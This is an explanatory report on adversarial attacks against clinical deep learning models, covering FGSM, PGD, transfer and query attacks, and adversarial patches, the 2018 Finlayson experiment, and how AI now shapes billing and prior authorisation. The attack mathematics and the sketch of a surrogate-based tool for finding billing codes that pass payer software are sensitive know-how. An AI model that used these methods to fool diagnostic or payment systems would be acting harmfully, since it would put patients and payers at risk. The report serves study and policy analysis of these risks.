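# Adversarial attacks on clinical deep learning: the policy stakes and the problem of adapting defences to medicine

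## How a small change in patient data can change a model's output

Adversarial attacks on clinical deep learning are deliberate changes to patient data that make a medical model give a wrong output. The data may be a scan, a heart tracing or a set of billing codes, and the change may be too slight for a clinician to see. Researchers demonstrated similar attacks on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to attack neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) showed that such attacks also worked on three medical image classifiers. People disagree about how urgently health policy should respond, and much of that disagreement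 is about what an attacker needs to know and have access to, and what counts as a small change.

### What clinical models do

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which a developer sets by training the model on labelled examples. The best-known medical models classify images. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) lists models that detect diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) in photographs of the retina, lung disease in chest X-rays and skin cancer in close-up photographs. Related models outline organs or tumours. Others analyse heart tracings, estimate from a patient's record how likely a disease is, or assign the codes a hospital uses for billing. Insurers also use software to decide what to pay on claims.

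Research on attacks covers these uses unevenly. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed security research on healthcare AI in *SoK* and found that 41.1% of it concerned diagnosis from images and about 2% disease risk prediction. Most of what follows therefore concerns images, though the mathematics applies to any numerical input.

The model receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. From these, the model computes a score for each possible class and converts the scores into probabilities, such as 95% melanoma and 5% benign. The loss measures how wrong this answer is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In this example, the loss is about 0.05 if the lesion is a melanoma and about 3 if it is benign. Training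 repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the training examples.

### The attack as a search for the highest loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same method to adjust the input so that the loss rises, leaving the weights unchanged. This is called an evasion attack, and it targets a finished model. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data or the model's parameters, so the model is already faulty when the hospital receives it.

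With no limit on the changes the task would be trivial, since anyone can replace a scan with a different scan. The standard definition therefore gives the attacker a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change he may make. In the notation of Ma and colleagues, the attacker looks for

$$x_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(h(x'), y)$$

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label, *h* the model and ℓ the loss. The expression under "max" limits the attacker to inputs *x′* in which no number differs from the original by more than ε, and the attacker looks for the one with the highest loss. A typical ε for an ordinary digital image is 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step such a file can record.

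A budget can limit the largest change to any single value, the number of values that change by any amount, or the overall distance between the two inputs. Ma and colleagues say the per-value limit is the most common because it agrees with human perception. That reason concerns images, and it is only roughly true even for them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted the same limit but left better measures of visual similarity to future work.

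An attack can be untargeted, where the attacker accepts any wrong output, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. For a model with two possible outputs, disease or no disease, the two kinds of attack are the same because only one output is wrong.

Nobody can carry out the search by trial. If each of 150,528 values may go up one step, go down one step or stay put, the number of candidate images has more than seventy thousand digits. What makes the attack practical is the gradient, a list that gives, for every input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The routine that computes gradients for training computes this one too, at about the same cost. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

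$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(h(x), y))$$

Here ∇ₓℓ is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each value. The attack brightens or darkens each pixel by the full budget, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs, they showed an image whose label changed at a budget of about 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image.

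FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point for the whole journey. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a stronger attack takes short steps and looks again after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(h(x^{t-1}), y))\right)$$

The attacker begins at a random point inside the budget. At step *t* he computes the gradient at the current image, moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, which pulls back to the limit any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. Then he repeats. (Despite the word "descent", the loss goes up.)

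PGD became the usual test of a model's robustness because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. Using images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, they restarted the attack from up to 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended at different altered images but at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find anything much worse than PGD finds. They acknowledged that rare, far more damaging inputs could exist that PGD would miss, so a model that withstands PGD has passed a hard test but has not been proven safe. The same procedure works on a heart tracing, where the numbers are voltages over time. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes it as the most common way to find attacks when each value can change only by a limited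 amount.

### Why tiny changes add up and random noise does not

A linear model, the simplest kind of classifier, shows why these attacks are powerful. It multiplies each of the 150,528 input values, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds the products to get a score *s*. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then converts the score into a probability of disease. A score of −2.94 gives a probability of 5%, and a score of +2.94 gives 95%.

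Now add a perturbation η to the image *x*. With *w* for the list of weights, the new score is

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

so the change in the score is the perturbation multiplied, value by value, by the weights. To raise the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Every product is then positive and nothing cancels. The score rises by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average absolute weight and *n* the number of inputs.

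With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 1/255, one pixel value contributes about 0.00004, which is nothing. All of them together contribute 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. The score goes from −2.94 to about +2.96, and the probability of disease from 5% to just over 95%. No value in the image has moved by more than one brightness step. (A real attack would lose a little of this, because a pixel that is already fully black cannot go darker.)

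Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each value is equally likely to go up or down by 1/255, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they almost cancel and the expected effect is zero. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, the typical net change in the score is about 0.015, which moves the probability from 5% to roughly 5.1%. The designed change is about 388 times as strong, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. To have the same typical effect, noise would need an amplitude of one and a half times the entire brightness range, which is impossible in an image.

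A model can therefore cope with grainy scans and still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. When they added random noise as large as the FGSM changes to the training images, the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, so training on noise gave almost no protection against the attack.

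Deep networks are not linear, so the linear example does not apply to them exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it applies well enough, because engineers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) compares rival explanations. The earliest held that adversarial examples sit in pockets of the input space that ordinary data almost never reach. A later one blames nonrobust features, which are patterns that help prediction but that a very small change can reverse. If this later account is right, a model that learns to ignore such patterns loses real diagnostic information, and therefore some accuracy on unaltered inputs. Whichever explanation is correct, the linear example proves that high dimension alone is enough to make a model vulnerable, but it does not show how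 much other causes contribute in a real clinical network.

### What the attacker knows and what he can touch

The formulas assume that the attacker can compute the model's gradient. Security researchers state such assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is that they represent the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

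One of the two main routes for black-box attackers is to query the model repeatedly and use its answers to work out which changes to the input push it towards an error. If the model reports probabilities, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. If it reports only a diagnosis, the attacker can search along the boundary where the diagnosis changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to an online service but conspicuous in a clinic, where each query is a patient's scan.

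The other route needs few queries or none. The attacker trains a surrogate, a stand-in model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the result to the real target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used 800 queries to build surrogates for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and the transferred examples fooled them 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively. Those services are a decade old, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, but they showed that keeping a model's internals secret is weak protection. On the linear account, examples transfer because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so the same pattern of increases and decreases in the input values hurts them all. Evidence in *Practical Black-Box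 Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) is consistent with this account, since surrogates whose gradient signs agreed less often with the target's also produced examples that transferred less well.

Chang and colleagues examined who in a health system holds which of these powers. Patients normally have no access to the model, but they supply some of the data, and more of it with telemedicine. Clinicians and their staff can submit and alter inputs and see outputs, which is all that a black-box attack requires. Insurers have a financial interest in the result but usually little technical access, so they would probably need a partner. Outside criminals can get in through weaknesses in hospital systems, such as the archives that store scans.

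An attacker who cannot edit files has a further option. Brown, Mané and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) that a printed sticker, placed anywhere in view of the camera, can make a classifier ignore the rest of the scene and report a class of the attacker's choice. In the example that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reproduces, a banana with the patch beside it comes out as a toaster. The attacker designs the patch *p* by solving

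$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,l,t}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where *A* pastes the patch into image *x* at position *l* with rotation and scale *t*, and *ŷ* is the answer he wants. The 𝔼 stands for an average over many images, positions and rotations, and it explains why one patch works on pictures the attacker has never seen. The patch is perfectly visible. Its limit is the area it covers, and inside that area the pixels may take any value. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that an ophthalmologist could fix one to the lens of a retinal camera and never touch a file.

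### Families of defence

Defenders have tried to interfere at almost every stage between the scanner and the output:

- Train on attacks: the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels (adversarial training).
- Detect: a second program looks for signs of manipulation and rejects the input or refers it to a person.
- Clean: software filters or reconstructs the input before the model reads it, in the hope of wiping out the perturbation.
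- Certify: the developer proves, for a given input, that no change within a stated budget alters the output.
- Seal the data: the imaging device stores a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture, so that any later edit shows.

Sealing the image at capture does not depend on the model, but it fails against a patch on the lens, because the patch is already in the picture when the camera seals it. The test that matters for detection and for changes to the model is an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones; a single study bypassed 13 of them.

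### Narrow and wide definitions

Formulations that use ε, the limit on the size of a change, rely on a narrow definition of an adversarial example as a correctly classified input plus a small change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) argues that this definition does not reflect how security works in practice. The paper defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an existing input.

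Their paper sorts attacks by how much freedom the attacker has. Its cases come from areas such as video piracy and voice assistants; the clinical ones in this report are illustrations.

| Attacker's freedom | What must hold | Clinical illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Nobody can tell the input from the original | A stored X-ray with each pixel one brightness step off |
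| Content-preserving perturbation | Changes may show, but the content stays the same | The same patient's skin photograph, rotated or cropped |
| Non-suspicious input | The input looks real | A genuine scan of somebody else |
| Content-constrained input | The input still does the job the attacker needs | A claim that still bills for the procedure |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | A meaningless image sent to a system that nobody watches |

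Most published defences address the top row. Gilmer and colleagues called such problems "toy games" because an attacker rarely has to stay that close to an original that nobody will compare with the altered version. The few recorded attacks outside laboratories support this view. Vassilev and colleagues cite an analysis of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred the images rather than optimising them.

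*12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* reports, at second hand, that rotating a scan may be enough to fool a model. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical algorithm that reads clinical notes for the risk of opioid misuse, and notes that carefully chosen synonyms can be enough to mislead a text model of that kind. Billing is the most familiar case. In upcoding, a provider bills for a more expensive diagnosis or service than the one that applies, which the 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues says is arguably already an adversarial attack on the software that sets payment. The paper adds a harder variant, in which each code is true on its own but the combination draws an unusually high payment. Calling the output "wrong" in that case means appealing to what the insurer intended the software to do.

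A fraudster has a reason to alter a patient's retinal photograph slightly rather than submit another patient's. Retinal photographs are almost as individual as fingerprints, and Finlayson and colleagues observed that software could compare a submitted image with the patient's earlier ones. A slightly altered photograph is still recognisable as the patient's, so it passes that check.

The definition used determines what a hospital or regulator can learn from a test result. Under the narrow definition, a developer can report robust accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs attacked within a stated budget, and products can be compared on it. The wide definition has no such measure, because nobody can list every input that a motivated person might think of. A model with excellent robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255 may still misclassify a rotated photograph, and no value of ε describes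 a billing code chosen to change the model's output.

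## The case for treating adversarial attacks as a health policy problem

The person who supplies data to a clinical model often has a financial interest in the result. A dermatologist who photographs a mole earns a fee if the insurer's software approves its removal. A drug company that submits scans from a trial may win approval if software shows that the tumours have shrunk. Finlayson and colleagues based the argument of their 2018 preprint on this conflict of interest, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues developed it for policymakers in *Science* the following year. They argued that health care already rewards people for shaping the information payers receive, and that software is reviewing more of that information. They concluded that some precautions are worth taking before anyone proves that an attack has happened.

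Ordinary computer security helps little here, because a doctor who uploads a photograph is an authorised user and does not need to break into the insurer's network.

### The 2018 experiment

Finlayson and colleagues first had to show that the attacks worked on medical models. They built three classifiers that imitated well-known published systems. One checked retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist, one checked chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), and one checked close-up skin photographs for melanoma. The researchers started each classifier from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

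They attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD and a budget ε of 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about five brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The researchers judged the changes invisible to people. For the black-box attack, they used a second ResNet-50, trained separately, as the surrogate.

The researchers also compared adversarial patches with a control patch, which was a piece of the ordinary medical image that the model had most confidently assigned to the attacker's target class. If any conspicuous sticker could fool the models, the control would have worked as well as the computed patch.

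| Input | Retina: accuracy | Chest X-ray: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

A model that guesses at random between two possible answers is right half the time on evenly balanced cases. An accuracy of 0% means that the attacker chose the answer for every image. The models' average confidence under the white-box PGD attack was 100%, so a clinic could not have used low confidence as a warning sign.

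The control patch did less damage than the computed ones, but accuracy understates the damage it did. The researchers also reported the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The natural patch cut the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539 on chest X-rays and from 0.858 to 0.482 on skin images. Pasting in a piece of someone else's image, without any mathematics, therefore left two of the three models about as good as chance at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The computed patches reversed the ranking almost completely, with AUROCs of 0.005 or less.

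The black-box results deserve some caution because the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, so many researchers would call this a grey-box attack. Finlayson and colleagues considered the assumption fair because medical developers tend to reuse a few standard networks. They also fed the altered files straight into undefended models that they had built themselves. The experiment did not test whether a fraudster could get an altered file through a real insurer's systems.

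### Who would gain from a wrong answer

The preprint discusses motives mainly in the United States, where many doctors and hospitals are paid fee-for-service, so they earn more when they provide more services. It cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Such totals are shaky, so the size of the motive is harder to establish than its existence. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*, a brief from a health policy research organisation, says there is no estimate of how much fraud costs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. The $63 billion in improper Medicare payments that the government reported for 2026 includes honest paperwork errors.

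**Providers** have the most direct motive. Finlayson and colleagues describe a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To stop such fraud, an insurer might require a melanoma classifier to confirm each case before it pays for an excision. In the 2019 article, they expect fraudsters to begin by submitting photographs of other patients' moles, then turn to invisible changes once insurers check whose skin is in the picture. Fraudsters would do best to alter images of borderline cases, because specialists disagree about those and a human reviewer could not show that the model's answer was wrong.

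With billing codes, a provider could automate the search for the combination that pays the most or is least likely to be refused.

Insurers may want a negative result. The preprint describes a hypothetical government rule under which an insurer must pay for vitrectomy, an eye operation, whenever a deep learning system confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer cannot change the rule, but it could add noise to the mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. This works only if the insurer handles the images while somebody else controls the model. An insurer that runs its own model could more simply raise the threshold for approval.

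**Drug and device companies** could gain from adversarial attacks if regulators let software read trial results. Cancer trials often measure success by how much tumour is visible on CT scans. The preprint cites a study that put the median revenue of a cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion four years after approval. A company could add adversarial noise to the scans taken after treatment and leave the earlier ones alone, and members of the public who later inspected the images would see nothing odd. Finlayson and colleagues allow that some trialists might want the money, while others might nudge a borderline result for a product they believed would save lives.

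Physicians may simply want their patients to get care. In the 2019 article, an insurer uses a risk score to refuse opioid prescriptions, and a doctor is certain that her patient needs the drug. She could enter particular codes or phrases in the record to guarantee approval. She would not profit from this, so penalties designed to make fraud unprofitable would do little to deter her.

### The grey zone between fraud and accepted practice

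The *Science* article says that adding computed noise to a photograph to get paid would be plain fraud. Much of what doctors already do to get claims paid is harder to classify. The article's main example comes from the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists. Its website advised members not to bill for metabolic syndrome (then coded 277.7) when the patient was obese, a combination insurers were likely to refuse. The society suggested billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

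Every code on the revised claim is true, but the doctor has left out another true code because including it can lead the payer's system to deny the claim. This resembles an evasion attack in form, since the content stays accurate and the doctor knowingly makes a small change that reverses the output. Yet the patient really has the conditions and may well be entitled to the care. The article takes the advice from a 2005 paper, so the case is weak evidence about current billing rules, but it shows that professional bodies were openly teaching this kind of adjustment long before deep learning.

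Existing legal categories fit the example poorly. KFF explains that Medicare fraud requires someone to knowingly submit false information or misrepresent facts. Upcoding with inaccurate codes can count as abuse, a separate category that does not depend on intent in the same way. A claim that contains only accurate codes is hard to place in either category. Images raise the same difficulty. Rotating a skin photograph to a particular angle can fool a classifier, but a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, and an investigator would have to prove why she chose that one.

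Finlayson and colleagues wanted lawyers and ethicists involved as well as engineers. A more robust model might give the same result when the camera is rotated, but someone still has to decide whether a doctor who rotates it on purpose has done anything wrong.

### Acting early or waiting

The *Science* article presents a serious case for waiting, based on the "procrastination principle" from the history of the internet. In a 1984 paper, Saltzer and two co-authors described a network design in which the network stays simple and users at its end points solve problems as they arise. Leaving a future problem alone can keep a system flexible, and people understand the problem better by the time it arrives.

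In medicine, the principle is a reason to avoid rules based on a wrong guess about the attacker. Suppose that in 2019 a regulator had required every medical image classifier to withstand changes of 1/255 per pixel. Developers would have spent money, and perhaps lost accuracy, to meet a standard that doesn't cover attacks using billing codes or rotated photographs. The authors feared that early rules of this kind could stall development and leave health systems less able to deal with unforeseen threats.

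They nevertheless argued that waiting was not enough. Hospital software is slow and expensive to update, so a weakness that developers build in today may stay for years. Motives to manipulate models were also growing, along with the number of models open to manipulation.

They also rejected the opposite course of keeping vulnerable models out of clinics until developers had made them resilient. Millions of patients might benefit from these models in the meantime, and developers were not close to achieving this resilience. Defenders have to stop every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, because an attacker needs only one that works. The defences known at the time also reduced accuracy, so requiring them could lead to more wrong diagnoses in patients whose data nobody had tampered with.

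The remaining steps are modest. The article proposes extending the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the US rules on how laboratories handle samples, to cover good practice against tampering, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image at capture. The preprint adds that a third party could process raw images, so that neither the payer nor the provider handles them on the way to the model. Both measures need computer infrastructure that many hospitals lack. But neither depends on forecasting adversarial attacks correctly, since a fingerprint exposes a crude edit as readily as a computed one. Neither would stop a doctor from leaving out a true code.

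### Payers' use of AI in 2026

The 2018 preprint called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would start requiring algorithms to confirm certain diagnoses before paying. Eight years later, software plays a large part in payment decisions, though mostly in ways other than confirming diagnoses.

PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports on the Peterson Health Technology Institute's January 2026 workshop with hospital systems, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. Much of it concerned prior authorisation, the insurer's approval that a doctor must get before treating a patient. Insurers use AI to sort and evaluate the requests, and doctors' offices use it to write the justification, fill in the forms and draft appeals. Several participants described "bot wars", in which the two sides' programs exchange messages and multiply the traffic on each request. Both sides have large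 sums at stake. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, citing Reuters, reports that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026 and that HCA, a hospital company, expects to save about $400 million.

Insurers also use software to review claims after treatment. According to PHTI, some use algorithms that find unusually expensive visit codes and automatically reduce them to cheaper ones, a practice called downcoding. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict downcoding.

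Traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation, has moved in the same direction. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* lists 13 kinds of treatment under review in six states, including spinal injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies, one per state, use AI to help check requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that the treatments accounted for 5.3% of 2024 spending in Part B, which covers outpatient care.

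The companies have a stake in the outcome because CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from denied claims and penalises them for inappropriate decisions or high rates of appeal, according to HPPR's public radio report *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). Doctors and patients have complained of delays and wrongful refusals. Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain (TechTarget, *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*). An attempt in the Senate to end the trial failed on a party-line vote in July, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

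The review has already changed how much care people receive. In a letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, health policy researchers Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and that of the other services by 19.5% in the first six months. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors who believe it was necessary now have the same motive as in the opioid example, but on a large scale.

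CMS says that a licensed clinician makes the decision whenever the software recommends not paying. That protects patients against mistaken refusals, although critics doubt that busy clinicians will overrule the software. The rule does much less to protect Medicare against manipulated requests, because a doctor who alters an input wants approval. Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, has said that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. If approvals go through without a human reader, the decisions an attacker would want are the ones with the least supervision.

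The forecast was therefore right about how much software would influence payment, but less accurate about the software's inputs. CMS describes checking medical necessity against coverage criteria, and PHTI describes programs that process notes, forms and codes. Neither describes a classifier that must find melanoma or retinopathy in an image before the insurer pays. The pixel attacks of the 2018 experiment have few obvious targets in these systems. The preprint's remarks on words and billing codes, which it treated as a side issue, apply much more directly.

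### AI-assisted documentation and higher bills

Providers have adopted AI just as quickly. AI scribes draft clinical notes from the audio of consultations, and other tools suggest codes based on the finished record. In the US, a fuller note can justify a higher payment for the same visit because it records more of what the doctor considered and treated. Some scribes also prompt the doctor about possible diagnoses. Futurism's *AI Is Causing Healthcare Costs to Surge*, relaying the health news site STAT, quotes a hospital executive on software that detects a urinary infection in the conversation and prompts the doctor to decide whether to add it to the visit's diagnoses.

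Vendors of ambient AI scribes advertise the tools' effect on revenue. The *Policy brief* on ambient AI scribes and the "coding arms race" notes that one vendor, Ambience Healthcare, said in its July 2025 funding announcement that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Earlier advertising focused on saving doctors time.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful available study of doctors' billing. It compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, all in one California health system, before and after adoption. Medicare bases doctors' fees on relative value units, which measure the work in each service. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than the comparison group, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week,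 so part of the gain came from extra visits. Insurers refused their claims no more often than before. The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra billing reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

PHTI gives a figure roughly four times as high, $1,004 per provider per month. This figure deserves less weight because it comes from a report on the returns customers get from Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe.

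For hospital stays, insurers supply most of the numbers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents many of them, estimated that more intensive coding added $942 million to its companies' spending between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that $653 million of this came from some 55,000 additional cases that hospitals had classified as complex. An earlier BCBSA analysis of women who had given birth found that diagnoses of a serious anaemia from blood loss rose steeply at some hospitals, but many of the women diagnosed never had the transfusion or other treatment that the condition usually requires.

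That mismatch is hard to explain by sicker patients alone, because sicker patients should also have received more treatment, but it does not establish that AI caused the rise. DHInsights points out that the maternity study did not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, or whether they used any. The American Hospital Association replied in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the accusations are unsubstantiated and that hospitals are treating older patients with more chronic disease. An analyst at HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, argued that the tools often find conditions that were already in the record but that staff had failed to code. In LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026), the companies that make billing tools blame the billing system. Insurers and hospitals both have money at stake, but they agree that coding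 intensity has risen. However, Axios reported in April 2026 that good data for 2025, when scribes spread widely, did not yet exist.

### Ordinary gaming and computed attacks

Higher bills from AI scribes are easy to mistake for the attacks that Finlayson and colleagues predicted. A scribe that records every symptom raises the payment because the payer's own rules reward complete notes. If the patient has the condition and the rules pay for it, the payer's software has made no error, and there has been no attack under either definition of an adversarial example. If the code is false, the provider has upcoded. That is gaming, and arguably an attack in the preprint's wide sense, but people upcoded for decades without a model.

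A computed attack also requires somebody to use information about the payer's model, such as its gradients, its answers to test inputs or a surrogate model, to search for an input that changes its decision. None of the studies or news reports above describes anyone doing this. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found such attacks in health care, and the recent evidence on billing gives no reason to revise that.

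However, the means are more readily available than they were in 2019. A large hospital system holds years of claims and the insurer's decision on each one, the labelled data a developer would need to train a surrogate model. A vendor could then sell a tool that suggests the set of accurate codes the surrogate rates most likely to pass. Its designers might see it as a way to avoid unfair refusals, much as the Endocrine Society saw its advice.

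Repeated requests could supply the same information. One provider at the PHTI workshop complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". A program that rewords and resubmits a refused request gains a little information about the payer's system each time, as an attacker does by querying a model that reports only its decision. PHTI puts the provider's cost at $20 to $30 for each round of a prior authorisation request, so 1,000 attempts would cost $20,000 to $30,000. That is far too much to spend on one spinal injection, but not on finding wording that works for thousands of requests. Automation would lower the cost.

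Insurers might not notice a program that searched for profitable codes. PHTI reports that some insurers look for fraud and overbilling by comparing a doctor's codes with those of colleagues who treat similar patients. This catches doctors who bill for the most expensive visit every time, but the program could use the colleagues' average as a limit and stay just under it.

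## The case that other risks deserve attention first

Samuel Finlayson, first author of both the 2018 preprint and the *Science* article, does not consider adversarial attacks the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019), which he posted when the article came out, he answers that question with "Nowhere close!" He thinks first of models used on patients unlike those in their training data, models that learn accidental cues instead of disease, discriminatory bias, overdiagnosis and lost jobs. He and his co-authors wrote about attacks because senior people at hospitals and insurers, who were investing heavily in machine learning, generally did not know that adversarial examples existed.

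Sceptics say that nobody has documented a computed adversarial attack on a clinical model in use, and that anyone able to mount one has easier ways to cheat. They also argue that models can harm patients without any attacker, so spending on robustness takes money away from fixing more urgent problems.

### Errors without an attacker

A model can fail without any tampering if a hospital uses it on the wrong patients. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, about four in five of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where 1% have it, only one in twelve of the same model's alarms is right, and the other eleven people face unnecessary tests. The FAQ therefore recommends that buyers ask which population a model learned from, how the data have changed since, and whether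 staff know what to do with a positive result.

Ordinary errors can be frequent even on familiar data. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a model to find breast cancer in mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. On unaltered test images from the same centre, it missed 30 of 74 cancers and raised a false alarm on 45 of 364 healthy images. The model was experimental, so its error rate is weak evidence about commercial products. But a model that made errors this often could do considerable harm without any attack.

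Finlayson replies that the two problems overlap. An attack searches for a model's worst performance on new data, and it exposes models that have not learned to ignore irrelevant changes, such as a slight rotation of the image. Clinicians have reason to distrust such a model even if no one means to exploit it. But the overlap is limited, because attacks find patterns that almost never arise by chance, while a new scanner or group of patients changes the data in quite different ways. Experiments would have to show whether training against attacks also helps with these changes.

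The sceptics' ranking also has a weakness, since it rests on judgement. The FAQ lists the larger dangers but does not estimate how many patients each one harms.

### The record of real attacks

Finlayson and colleagues had found no computed attack in health care by 2019. The FAQ calls attacks on imaging systems "hypothetical" because Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software for approvals. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would use adversarial examples to injure patients, noting that ways of hacking pacemakers had existed for more than a decade and few people seemed motivated to use them.

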